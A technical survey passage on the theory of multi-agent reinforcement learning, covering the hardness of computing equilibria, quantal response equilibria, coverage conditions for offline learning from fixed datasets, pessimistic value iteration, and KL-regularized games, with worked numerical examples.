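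The problem is PPAD-hard for a constant error if the equilibrium conditions must hold from every state. If they only have to hold on average over the starting state, the hardness of PPAD implies hardness for an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Extending this result to a constant error requires also assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states a version of the conjecture in which it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even a certain constant fraction of a circuit's gates approximately. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has announced a proof of the original, stronger form. With that proof, the constant-error result needs no assumption beyond the hardness of PPAD.

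Single-controller games become easy again if the players can share a random seed at the start. The controller alone determines how often play visits each state, so ordinary no-regret learning efficiently finds a CCE that is a mixture of stationary policies. The mixture is not a Markov policy, because the seed correlates the players' actions across states.

### Seeing the whole recommended policy in advance

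Unlike V-learning, MAMEX targets a CE in which each player sees its entire recommended policy before play. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) calls this a normal-form correlated equilibrium and studies how hard it is to compute when the game is known.

Backward computation fails here for a different reason. Suppose player 1 can stop and earn 1.25, or continue to the coordination game from an earlier section, where it earns 2 if both players choose X and 1 if both choose Y. If a fair coin picks between X and Y, player 1 averages 1.5 by continuing, so under the backward method it continues. But once player 1 has read its whole policy, it knows which action the coin picked. If the coin picked Y, player 1 gains by stopping, because it earns 1.25 instead of 1.

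The remedy is to use, at each state, a CE in which a player who obeys expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation. Always choosing X qualifies, but the coin does not, because player 1 expects 2 after X and 1 after Y. The mediator then draws the recommendations for different states independently, so reading the whole policy gives a player no useful information about its future payoff.

To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries every combination of constant payoffs on a grid and solves a linear program for each. With n players, it takes time S·(AH/ε)^O(n), up to a polynomial in the length of the input. If the grid has 100 possible payoffs per player, there are 10,000 combinations for two players and 10²⁰ for ten.

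Anagnostides and colleagues show that little improvement is possible if the recommendations must be independent across states. The problem is then PPAD-hard with just two steps, either for many players with two actions each and an error of order 1/n, or for three players and an exponentially small error. The hardness result does not apply without the independence requirement.

### Quantal response as an alternative target

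Nash equilibria are also unstable. Suppose two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.49 to a player. The player's best response puts all the probability on the first, but a small estimation error can reverse their order and move all the probability to the second. Learners that fit value functions to data always make such errors.

In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026) therefore aim for a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium. In the most familiar form of quantal response, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ·payoff), and a larger λ makes the player more rational. With λ = 10, the two actions above get probabilities of about 0.525 and 0.475, and reversing their values only swaps these probabilities.

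The players are also averse to risk, both from the other players' actions and from the environment. One standard risk measure replaces the average of an uncertain payoff u with

−(1/τ)·log E[ exp(−τ·u) ].

For an even chance of 0 or 1, this is about 0.28 when τ = 2, whereas the average is 0.5. Equivalently, each player plans for an imaginary adversary that may distort the other players' behaviour but is penalised for doing so. Earlier work by Mazumdar and colleagues (2025) showed that no-regret learning can compute this equilibrium efficiently in one-step games when the players are risk-averse enough and λ is small enough.

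The algorithm of Gonzales and colleagues works backwards through the steps of an episode, as Xie and colleagues' does. It fits optimistic linear Q-functions and solves for the new equilibrium at each state. Its regret is at most of order

L·B·√(d³·H³·K) + K·H·( ε_env + L·(ε_pol + ε_eq) ), with B = H·(1 + log|A|/λ).

Here d is the number of features, L is a constant for the environment risk, and the three ε terms are errors in computing the two risk measures and the equilibrium. The average regret falls below ε after about d³H⁵/ε² episodes if these errors are negligible, L is constant, and B is close to H. If the errors are not negligible, the second term grows in proportion to K, so more data do not reduce its contribution to the average regret. The features describe joint actions, so d can still grow exponentially with the number of players.

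The main drawback is that players may still gain, in the ordinary sense, by deviating. Even without risk aversion, a quantal response can lose up to (log A)/λ per step, where A is the player's number of actions. With five actions, ten steps and λ = 10, the total loss can reach 1.6 out of a possible 10. Lowering this bound to 0.1 requires λ to be about 161. But a player with a large λ and little risk aversion is close to an ordinary Nash player, and the guarantee of efficient computation no longer applies.

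In experiments on standard coordination tasks, agents trained with this method performed about as well with their training partners as agents trained to play Nash equilibria. They did substantially better with new partners.

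## What a fixed dataset must cover

The learners in the earlier sections could play more episodes wherever they were unsure. A learner with a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of past driving, cannot test an action that nobody took. The behaviour in the records determines what it can learn, and more records of the same kind may add nothing.

### Three notions of coverage

For two-player zero-sum games, Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, compare three conditions on the data. Let dₕ(s, a, b; π) be the probability that players who follow π are in state s at step h and choose actions a and b. Let Dₕ(s, a, b) be the corresponding probability for the process that produced the data. The concentrability coefficient of π is

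C(π) = max over h, s, a, b of dₕ(s, a, b; π) / Dₕ(s, a, b).

If π chooses some pair of actions half the time and the data contain it 1% of the time, the ratio for that pair is 50. If the data never contain it, the coefficient is infinite, and the data do not cover π.

The conditions differ in which policies the data must cover. The last column of the table gives the number of action pairs the data must cover under each condition, for a one-step game with ten actions per player and an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

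| Notion | The data must contain | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single-policy coverage | Everything that an equilibrium (μ⋆, ν⋆) reaches | 1 |
| Unilateral coverage | Everything that (μ⋆, ν) and (μ, ν⋆) reach, for all μ and ν | 19 |
| Uniform coverage | Every state and pair of actions at every step | 100 |

The coefficient for unilateral coverage is

C⋆ = min over equilibria (μ⋆, ν⋆) of max over μ, ν of max{ C(μ⋆, ν), C(μ, ν⋆) }.

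Because the coefficient takes a minimum over equilibria, the data need to cover deviations from only one equilibrium. It is enough to check deterministic deviations, since every other policy is a mixture of them. The coefficient is always at least the larger of the two players' action counts. In rock-paper-scissors, data that contain all nine action pairs equally often reach this lower bound. A player who deviates to rock meets each of the opponent's actions a third of the time, and each of those pairs makes up a ninth of the data, so the ratio is 3.

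### Why one good policy is enough for one agent

A single agent can learn from data that cover one good policy if it is pessimistic. For each policy π, it computes a value V_low(π) that with high probability does not exceed the true value V(π), by subtracting a penalty wherever data are scarce. It then chooses the policy π̂ with the highest V_low. For any other policy π,

V(π̂) ≥ V_low(π̂) ≥ V_low(π) = V(π) − [ V(π) − V_low(π) ].

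The bracket depends only on how well the data cover π. So π̂ is nearly as good as any policy the data cover well, and nearly optimal if they cover an optimal policy well. The agent doesn't need to learn the returns of actions missing from the data.

The equilibrium gap depends on how much each player could gain by deviating. Whether a policy is an equilibrium can therefore depend on an action that is missing from the dataset, even if no player takes that action under the policy.

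### Two games that the data cannot tell apart

Cui and Du prove this with two one-step games whose payoff matrices differ in one entry. Each entry is the payoff to the max player, who chooses the row.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| **a₂** | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, b₁ is better than b₂ for the min player in either row, and the max player's best reply to b₁ is a₁, so the only equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). In game 2, a₂ is better than a₁ for the max player in either column, and the min player's best reply to a₂ is b₂, so the only equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). The dataset contains (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) equally often and never contains (a₂, b₁). It therefore covers the equilibrium of both games, with a coefficient of only 3.

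Suppose the learner plays a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q. The gap is the sum of what each player could gain by deviating. In a zero-sum game, this equals the most the max player could earn against the learner's column policy, minus the least the learner's row policy could earn. Evaluating one deviation for each player gives a lower bound on the gap.

In game 1, the max player can deviate to a₁ and earn 0.25q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 − 0.25q. The min player can deviate to b₁ and hold the payoff to 0.25p. Hence

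gap₁ ≥ 0.5 − 0.25(p + q).

In game 2, the max player can deviate to a₂ and earn q + 0.75(1 − q) = 0.75 + 0.25q. The min player can deviate to b₂, which holds the payoff to 0.5p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.25p. Hence

gap₂ ≥ 0.25(p + q).

The two gaps add up to at least 0.5, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more. The data look the same in both games, so the learner must choose p and q without knowing which game it faces, and more data of the same kind would not help. The bound is exact, because p = q = 1/2 gives a gap of 0.25 in both games.

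The example also works in larger games. Cui's thesis, *Learning in Structured Multi-agent Systems with Provable Guarantees* (2025), adds actions that neither player wants to use. Against the original actions, the max player's added actions give a payoff of 0 and the min player's give a payoff of 1. The data contain every pair that involves an original action, except (a₂, b₁). With ten actions per player, the data cover 35 pairs, but leaving out (a₂, b₁) still causes a gap of 0.25.

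Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) independently found a similar pair of games in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, with three actions per player and payoffs between −1 and 1. Their data contain only the two candidate equilibria, and the two gaps add up to at least 2. They also use the first game to explain why unilateral coverage is enough. Its equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), with payoff 0. The other payoffs in row a₂ are 1, so the min player would lose by leaving b₂, and the other payoffs in column b₂ are −1, so the max player would lose by leaving a₂. These five payoffs are enough to show that (a₂, b₂) is an equilibrium, whatever the other four are.

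### Pessimistic Nash value iteration

Cui and Du's algorithm for data with unilateral coverage is pessimistic for both players. Online, Xie and colleagues gave the max player the upper estimate so that it would explore. Here it gets the lower one:

1. Estimate rewards and transition probabilities from the frequencies in the data.
2. Work backwards from the last step. For each state and pair of actions, compute the estimated reward plus the expected next value. Subtract a penalty to get Q_low and add the same penalty to get Q_up. The penalty is of order H/√n(s, a, b), where n(s, a, b) counts the records, and both estimates stay within the range of possible values.
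3. At each state, solve the matrix game Q_low and keep the max player's policy. Solve Q_up separately and keep the min player's policy. The values of these two games serve as V_low and V_up for the step before.

Solving the two matrix games separately works here because the max player's policy guarantees at least V_low against every opponent in the pessimistic game, and at least as much in the true game.

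With high probability, the max player's shortfall from the value of the game is at most twice the sum of the expected penalties under (μ⋆, ν), where ν is the min player's solution of the pessimistic game. The proof uses unilateral coverage only to ensure that the data cover this pair, which combines one player's equilibrium policy with some policy of the other.

The rate follows from a short calculation. In the simplest version, the algorithm splits n episodes into H parts and uses one part for each step. A combination (s, a, b) then appears about nD/H times, and its penalty is about H·√(H/(nD)). Since D ≥ d/C⋆, the expected penalty at one step is at most

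Σ d·H·√( H·C⋆/(n·d) ) = H·√(H·C⋆/n)·Σ √d ≤ H·√(H·C⋆/n)·√(S·A·B).

The last inequality holds because the square roots of S·A·B numbers that sum to 1 add up to at most √(S·A·B). Over H steps, the gap is of order √(C⋆·S·A·B·H⁵/n).

A refined version saves a factor of H² under the root. Its penalties depend on how much the next value varies, and it uses part of the data to compute a rough value function, so that it only has to estimate small corrections from the rest. This gives

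gap ≲ √( C⋆·S·A·B·H³/n ),

or about C⋆·S·A·B·H³/ε² episodes, provided n is at least C⋆·S·A·B·H⁴. With 100 states, ten actions each, ten steps, C⋆ = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 billion episodes. In games where the players take turns, the same algorithm achieves a bound without the factor A·B, which matches the lower bound for a single agent.

### From A·B to A + B

The factor A·B comes from the sum of square roots, where both players may randomize. It is avoidable because the min player always has a best reply ν to μ⋆ in the pessimistic game that picks a single action at each state. With this ν, at most S·A combinations of state and actions have positive probability, so the sum is at most √(S·A). The same argument for the other player gives √(S·B).

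Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove a bound with A + B for discounted games, where 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon. Their algorithm also iterates pessimistic values for both players, but it uses the whole dataset every time. It needs about

C_clip·S·(A + B) / ( (1 − γ)³·ε² ) transitions,

where the clipped coefficient C_clip replaces the probability d in C⋆ by min{ d, 1/(S·(A + B)) }. Once a deviation visits a combination with probability above 1/(S·(A + B)), visiting it more often no longer raises the amount of data required.

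Clipping can make the coefficient much smaller. Suppose a game has one state, ten actions per player and a non-random equilibrium, and the data contain the 19 relevant action pairs equally often. Each pair then makes up 1/19 of the data. Each deviation plays one of these pairs with probability 1, so C⋆ is 19. Clipping lowers that probability to 1/20, so C_clip is 19/20, or 0.95.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors when the error ε is below about the effective horizon divided by log(A + B). Later work on tabular, discounted two-player zero-sum games can therefore improve the worst-case rate by at most a logarithmic factor. The upper bound holds for every meaningful ε and, unlike the refined bound of Cui and Du, does not require a minimum amount of data.

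### Many players and strategy-wise bonuses

With more players, limiting the deviating player to single actions is not enough. If ten players have five actions each, the other nine may still randomize over 5⁹ (about two million) joint actions, and penalizing each one separately makes the total penalty far too large.

Cui and Du (2022), in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus*, instead compute one penalty for the whole randomized choice at a state. They illustrate the benefit with an average of k unknown numbers, each observed n/k times. A pessimistic estimate of each number subtracts about √(k/n), so the average of these estimates is also too low by about √(k/n). A pessimistic estimate of the average itself needs to subtract only about 1/√n, because the errors in the separate numbers largely cancel.

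For a policy π at state s, the two kinds of penalty are of order

H·Σₐ π(a | s)/√n(s, a) and H·√( L·Σₐ π(a | s)²/n(s, a) ).

The factor L makes the second penalty valid for every policy at once. L is about A₁ + … + Aₘ, multiplied by S in general-sum games. Suppose the ten players randomize uniformly in a one-state game and the data contain all 9,765,625 joint actions equally often. L is then about 50, and the second penalty is smaller than the first by a factor of about 440. The number of samples needed scales with the square of the penalty, so it falls by a factor of almost 200,000.

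In general-sum games, pessimism about every value is not enough. The learner must be pessimistic about what a policy earns and optimistic about what a deviation from it could earn. For each product policy π, the algorithm computes the upper bound

Σᵢ [ V_up,ᵢ(best deviation from π) − V_low,ᵢ(π) ]

on the true gap, again counted as the sum of the players' gains, and returns the policy for which this bound is smallest. The number of episodes is about

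m²·H⁴·S²·C⋆·(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε².

This guarantee for Nash equilibria has no exponential factor in m, the number of players, even though finding a Nash equilibrium through payoff queries can take exponentially many queries. Cui and Du explain that the coverage assumption supplies extra information about the equilibrium, since the dataset already contains the relevant samples.

Without such luck, C⋆ can itself be exponential in the number of players. If the equilibrium is a single joint action, the ten players have only 41 relevant joint actions. Data spread evenly over those give C⋆ = 41, while data spread evenly over all joint actions give C⋆ = 9,765,625. The bound also doesn't include computation. In the worst case the algorithm has to search through all policies, which is consistent with the hardness of computing a Nash equilibrium even when the game is known.

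### Coverage in feature space

With function approximation, a dataset can cover a pair of actions that it does not contain. Zhong and colleagues study the linear games of Xie and colleagues, with known feature vectors φ(s, a, b) of length d. Their algorithm is structured like pessimistic Nash value iteration, with the penalty β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) from the second section, where Λ now sums φφᵀ over the dataset. The gap is at most 4β times the "relative uncertainty", which is the largest expected sum of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) over an episode when one player plays its equilibrium policy and the other plays any policy. If the data cover the feature directions of these deviations in proportion to how often they occur, about d³H⁴/ε² episodes are enough, the same order as Xie and colleagues' online bound.

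In the 2×2 example, suppose the learner assumes that every payoff is a sum u(a) + v(b). The three observed payoffs then determine the fourth, which must be 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the equilibrium is (a₂, b₁), the one pair missing from the data. The assumption rules out both original games, since neither has this additive form. If the true game is in fact one of those two, the learner returns a policy with a gap of 0.25.

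### In what sense unilateral coverage is necessary

Researchers often call unilateral coverage necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) still does so, although it achieves a faster rate in n by penalizing departures from a reference policy. The claim is true in the worst case over a class of games. Cui and Du consider every pairing of a one-step game and a data distribution in which at most one deterministic deviation from an equilibrium is missing and the ratios for all the others are at most 2A + 2B. They prove that every algorithm has a gap of at least 0.25 on some pairing in this class. A coverage condition that all these pairings satisfy therefore cannot guarantee learning.

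Despite the theorem, learning can still succeed in some games where the data omit a deviation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the data show that a₁ earns 1 against both b₁ and b₂ but contain nothing about a₂. Every equilibrium has a deviation that the data do not cover. Yet (a₁, b₁) is certainly an equilibrium, because the max player cannot earn more than 1 and the min player cannot make a₁ earn less.

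Zhong and colleagues' lower bound is also worst-case. For every algorithm, there is a linear game and a dataset on which the expected gap is at least a constant times the relative uncertainty. Cui and Du note in a footnote that some conditions are neither weaker nor stronger than unilateral coverage, so another minimal condition might exist alongside it. An assumption about the payoffs, like the additive form above, can also make up for missing data.

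### The equilibrium is unknown

Checking unilateral coverage seems to require knowing the equilibrium that one is trying to learn from the data. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, call this the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum". They consider the condition ill-posed in general-sum games, which can have several equilibria, and impossible to verify in practice.

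The algorithms do not take the equilibrium or C⋆ as input; both appear only in the analysis. If a game has several equilibria, the bounds above depend on the one the data cover best. Single-agent theory likewise assumes that the data cover an optimal policy that is not known in advance.

The learner can also use the data to check its answer afterwards. In pessimistic Nash value iteration, V_up − V_low at the initial state is, with high probability, an upper bound on the gap of the returned policies. For many players, the quantity that the strategy-wise algorithm minimizes also bounds the gap. A small bound shows that the data were sufficient, while a large one means that either the data have poor coverage or the penalties are larger than necessary.

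On the 2×2 example, this check gives the exact gap. With plenty of data, the pessimistic payoff of the unseen pair is 0 and the optimistic one is 1, so Q_low is game 1 and Q_up is game 2. The algorithm returns a₁ from the first and b₂ from the second. The computed bound is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true gap of (a₁, b₂) in both games. This policy is worse than the even mixture, which has a gap of 0.25, but the bound shows that it is not an equilibrium.

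The objection is stronger before the data exist, because C⋆ does not specify what to collect. Uniform coverage of the joint actions would suffice, but their number grows exponentially with the number of players. Chen and Zhang instead require data on every unilateral deviation from a known reference policy, which one can check in advance. Their guarantee is for one-step games whose rewards include a penalty for departing from that policy, so the target is an equilibrium of a modified game. The bound also contains the factor exp(η·(m − 1)), where m is the number of players and a smaller η means a stronger penalty. For ten players and η = 1, this factor is about 8,100.

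## Learning from a fixed dataset with general function classes

The pessimistic algorithms of the previous section subtract a penalty at every state, which they compute from visit counts or from a matrix of known features. Neither is available for a general function class, such as a set of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues gave the first method for such classes in 2023. For each policy, it finds all the functions that fit the data and compares the highest and lowest values they predict at the start of the game.

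### From consistent functions to an estimated gap

The setting is a discounted game with m players and a fixed initial state s₀. The learner has n records (s, a, r, s′), a class Π of candidate joint policies, and a joint function class Fᵢ for each player. The set Π⁺ contains the candidates and every policy that results when one player deviates from a candidate. Let f(s, π) be the average of f(s, ·) under π. The algorithm has four steps:

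1. For every player i and every π in Π⁺, keep the functions f in Fᵢ that satisfy L(f, f) ≤ min over g in Fᵢ of L(g, f) + β. Here L(g, f) is the average of ( g(s, a) − rᵢ − γ·f(s′, π) )² over the records.
2. For each deviation π′, let V_up,ᵢ(π′) be the highest f(s₀, π′) among the functions kept for π′.
3. For each candidate π, let V_low,ᵢ(π) be the lowest f(s₀, π) among the functions kept for π.
4. Estimate the gap of π as the largest value, over players i and their deviations π′, of V_up,ᵢ(π′) − V_low,ᵢ(π). Return the candidate π̂ with the smallest estimate.

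Step 1 uses the exploiter algorithm's test with the policy held fixed. The slack β is of order V_max²·log(|F||Π⁺|/δ)/n, where V_max is the largest possible return and F contains all the players' functions. The same four steps work for all three equilibria, and only the allowed candidates and deviations change.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner can add the two players' gains instead of taking the larger one. This splits the estimate into a separate problem for each player, as in pessimistic Nash value iteration.

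### What the theorem charges for a deviation

Let Δᵢ(π) be the width V_up,ᵢ(π) − V_low,ᵢ(π). If the function classes meet the assumptions below exactly, then with high probability every candidate π satisfies

gap(π̂) ≤ gap(π) + maxᵢ min over π̃ of [ Δᵢ(π) + Δᵢ(π̃) + shortfallᵢ(π̃) ],

where π̃ ranges over player i's deviations from π. The shortfall of π̃ is the highest V_up,ᵢ of any deviation minus V_up,ᵢ(π̃).

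The proof first bounds the true gap of π̂ by its estimated gap, which is at most the estimated gap of π. For player i, the estimated gap of π is the highest V_up,ᵢ minus V_low,ᵢ(π). The highest V_up,ᵢ equals V_up,ᵢ(π̃) plus the shortfall, and V_up,ᵢ(π̃) exceeds the true value of π̃ by at most Δᵢ(π̃). V_low,ᵢ(π) is below the true value of π by at most Δᵢ(π). The true gain from switching to π̃ is at most gap(π), so player i's estimated gap is at most gap(π) plus the shortfall, Δᵢ(π̃) and Δᵢ(π).

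The width depends on the data through

Δᵢ(π) ≲ V_max/(1 − γ) · √( C(π)·log(|F||Π⁺|/δ)/n ).

Here C(π) is the largest ratio, over functions in the class, of the average squared Bellman error under π to that under the data. It never exceeds the concentrability coefficient, and it can be much smaller if functions that agree on the data must also agree elsewhere.

Unilateral coverage makes the width small for every deviation from an equilibrium. The theorem requires a small width for only one deviation per player, provided that its optimistic value is close to the highest. Suppose the deviation with the highest optimistic value, 0.60, has a width of 0.3, while another has an optimistic value of 0.58 and a width of 0.02. The second adds only 0.04 to the bound, which is the 0.02 gap between the optimistic values plus its width of 0.02. The algorithm does not have to find this deviation, π̃, because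 it appears only in the analysis.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with a 3×3 zero-sum game. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff and, in brackets, that action pair's share of the data. The pair (a₁, b₁) has share p₁, and each of the four pairs that differ from it in one action has share p₂. The table uses p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.001.

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 0.5 (50%) | 0.75 (0.1%) | 0.75 (0.1%) |
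| **a₂** | 0.25 (0.1%) | 0 (12.4%) | 0 (12.4%) |
| **a₃** | 0.25 (0.1%) | 0 (12.4%) | 0 (12.4%) |

The paper's text describes the column player as the maximizer, but (a₁, b₁) is an equilibrium only if the row player maximizes. With the roles corrected, each player loses 0.25 by deviating alone.

Under unilateral coverage, the bound is of order 1/(p₂ε²), because it requires an accurate payoff for all four rare pairs. For ε = 0.01 this is 10,000,000 records. The theorem instead gives

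max{ 1/p₂, 1/(p₁ε²) } = max{ 1,000, 20,000 } = 20,000 records,

ignoring constants and logarithms in both cases. The learner needs only enough records of the rare pairs to see that those deviations are bad. After that, the best deviation by optimistic value is to stay at (a₁, b₁), and half of the records measure that payoff.

The theorem also covers the earlier example in which a₁ gives the maximum payoff of 1 and the data omit a₂. No optimistic value for a₂ can exceed 1, so staying at a₁ has no shortfall. But the theorem does not help in the 2×2 example used to prove that unilateral coverage is necessary in the worst case. At the candidate (a₁, b₁), the unseen deviation has an optimistic payoff of 1, while staying gives 0.25. Every choice of π̃ therefore adds at least 0.75 to the bound.

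### Modelling state values instead

Zhang and colleagues also give a variant that avoids the exponential size of a joint function class by using a class Gᵢ of functions of the state alone. In a tabular game, log|G| is only about S, ignoring logarithmic factors.

A state value under π depends on the actions that π chooses, while the records contain the actions of whatever policy produced them. The variant corrects for this by importance weighting. It multiplies the loss of each record by π(a | s)/D(a | s), where D(a | s) is the probability with which the logging policy chose the joint action a. The learner must know these probabilities, and they must be positive wherever π's are. The number of records is then proportional to

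C_A · C_S · log(|G||Π⁺|/δ)/ε²,

where C_A is the largest importance weight and C_S measures how well the data cover the states. Multiplying the two worst cases is looser than using a single ratio for states and actions together.

The weights can bring back the exponential factor. If the data come from ten players who each chose uniformly among five actions, the weight for a single joint action is 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. The variant works better if the logged play was already close to equilibrium. If each player took its equilibrium action 90% of the time and each other action 2.5% of the time, the largest weight for the equilibrium, or for any deviation by one player to a single action, is about 103.

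Weighting single steps takes far fewer samples than weighting whole episodes. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the example of one state with two actions and uniformly random data. To evaluate a fixed sequence of actions by weighting episodes, the learner must multiply H weights of 2, one for each step. With 30 steps, only about one episode in a billion matches the sequence, although a few records of each action would be enough to learn the rewards. The variant that weights single steps avoids this product because its value functions connect one step to the next.

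### What the function class must contain

The theorem assumes realizability and Bellman completeness, at least approximately, for every policy in Π⁺. With ten players and 100 candidate policies each, there are 10²⁰ joint policies. This hardly affects the statistical bound, which depends on the logarithm of that number, about 46. But the function class must be complete for 10²⁰ Bellman operators, and a direct implementation would have to build a set of consistent functions for each policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for finding a CE or CCE, even in the tabular case.

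The guarantee also covers only deviations within the chosen policy class. To extend it to all deviations, Zhang and colleagues assume that, for every candidate policy, each player's class contains a response whose value is within ε_Π of the best response's. The ordinary gap is then at most the in-class gap plus ε_Π. Enlarging the policy class reduces ε_Π, but Fᵢ must then be complete for more operators.

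### What goes wrong with only the optimal value function

A function class would be much easier to find if it only had to contain the optimal value function Q⋆ and be complete for the one operator that defines Q⋆. Single-agent results show that these two conditions are not enough when the data cover only an optimal policy. Papers from 2022 and 2024 had already proved that containing Q⋆ (realizability) is not enough without completeness. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q⋆-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, February 2026) proved that adding completeness does not change this.

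In their example, the agent first chooses u or v. One of these has a mean reward higher by Δ and leads to a random state in a large group B. The other leads to a random state in a large group A. From group B the agent always reaches a state s_B, where action z gives a reward of 1. From group A it always reaches a state s_A, where either x or y gives a reward of 1, and z gives less. The data contain u and v equally often at the start, but only z at s_A and s_B.

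Going to group B and choosing z is safe and also optimal, and the data cover this plan well, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 2. An agent that reaches s_A has to guess between x and y, so it must identify which first action leads to group B. But Q⋆ does not distinguish the two groups, because the optimal value is 1 in every state of both.

There are two ways to find out. The agent can detect the small difference in reward, which takes about 1/Δ² records. Or it can wait until the same middle state appears in one record as the result of u or v and in another as the state before s_A or s_B. By the birthday argument this takes about √S records. With an extra factor for accuracy, the lower bound is

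n ≥ constant · (1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }.

For S = 10¹², Δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, this is on the order of ten million records, even for a class of four functions. If the data consist of whole episodes, a similar construction still gives a bound exponential in the horizon when S and 1/Δ are large enough.

The lower bound is consistent with the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. Their assumptions would require the class to contain the value function of the policy that always chooses z at the end. This function equals 1 in group B and is lower in group A, so a class that contains such a function for every possible division into groups has log|F| of order S. The example also fails to satisfy unilateral coverage, which for a single agent means covering every policy. It shows that one cannot both relax coverage and weaken the policy-by-policy assumptions to a condition on Q⋆ alone.

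Liu and colleagues conclude that estimating Q⋆ and deciding what to do are separate difficulties. In the example, the agent can narrow Q⋆ down to a few candidates and still not know which policy is safe. They show that the difficulty of deciding is removed by either a large enough gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With the penalty, they need on the order of 1/ε² samples, where earlier work needed 1/ε⁴.

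### Why a reference policy gives a faster rate

*Beyond Pessimism*, the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, studies the effect of such a penalty in zero-sum games with one step. Each player earns its payoff minus

(1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a)·log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the player follows the reference policy π_ref, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. One application is training language models, where the game's context is a user's prompt, the actions are two competing responses, the payoff is a human preference, and the reference policy is the model before this training.

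The algorithm uses no pessimism. It fits a payoff function ĝ from a class 𝒢 by least squares and computes the equilibrium of the penalized game with payoffs ĝ. If 𝒢 contains the true payoff function and the data have unilateral coverage with coefficient C, the gap in the penalized game is at most of order

(η + η³)·C·log(|𝒢|/δ)/n.

Without the penalty, the usual rate is 1/√n. The penalty allows the faster rate because it makes a player's best response a smooth function of the payoffs. The player chooses each action with probability proportional to π_ref(a)·exp(η·payoff(a)). When π_ref is uniform, this is the quantal response from an earlier section.

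Suppose one player has two equally good actions, a uniform reference and η = 1. If the player overestimates the first action by 0.1, it chooses that action with probability 0.525 instead of 0.5, and its penalized payoff falls by about 0.00125. If the error is ten times smaller, at 0.01, the loss is about 100 times smaller, at 0.0000125. Without the penalty, a player that always picks the action with the higher estimate can lose as much as the error itself. Since estimation errors shrink like 1/√n, a loss proportional to their square shrinks like 1/n.

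Unilateral coverage is enough even though the learned policies may choose pairs of actions that the data cover badly. The proof shows this by comparing the learned policies with the true equilibrium. An error in ĝ that raises one player's estimated payoff lowers the other's by the same amount, so the errors at pairs where both players depart from equilibrium cancel, leaving only the errors at unilateral deviations. The distance between the learned policies and the equilibrium is at most 2η times the largest of these errors, averaged over the opponent's equilibrium policy.

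The algorithm can also replace the exact equilibrium computation with self-play on ĝ. After T rounds, the players' latest policies have an additional error of order η/√T.

### The rate applies to the penalized game

As with the quantal response equilibrium, a policy with no gap in the penalized game can still have one in the original game. If the reference policy is uniform over A actions, the original gap can exceed the penalized gap by up to 2·(log A)/η, with each player contributing up to (log A)/η.

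To bring the original gap below ε, a learner could allow ε/2 for the penalty and ε/2 for the estimation error. The first requires η = 4·(log A)/ε, so the η³ term makes the number of records grow as 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε² for pessimistic methods. With five actions and ε = 0.1, η is about 64. Ignoring constants, the new rate then requires about 5 million times C·log|𝒢| records, compared with 100 times C·log|𝒢| for the 1/ε² rate. The new rate therefore helps when the penalty is part of the goal, as in language-model training, but not when the goal is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

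Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, extend the method to games with H steps. Their algorithm works backwards, fitting a Q-function at each step and solving the penalized game at each state. They state a bound of order (ηH⁵ + η³H⁹)·C·log|Q|/n, where |Q| is the size of the class of Q-functions. The theorem has the side condition

η ≤ 1/( 4H²·(1 + log(1/α)/η) ),

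where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. Multiplying out gives η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²). If a reference policy mixes two actions anywhere, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, while the right side is at most 0.25. The condition then fails for every η and H. It can hold only if the reference policies never randomize, but in that case the penalty forbids every other policy and there is nothing to learn. Unless a proof with a weaker condition exists, the 1/n rate is established only for games with one step.

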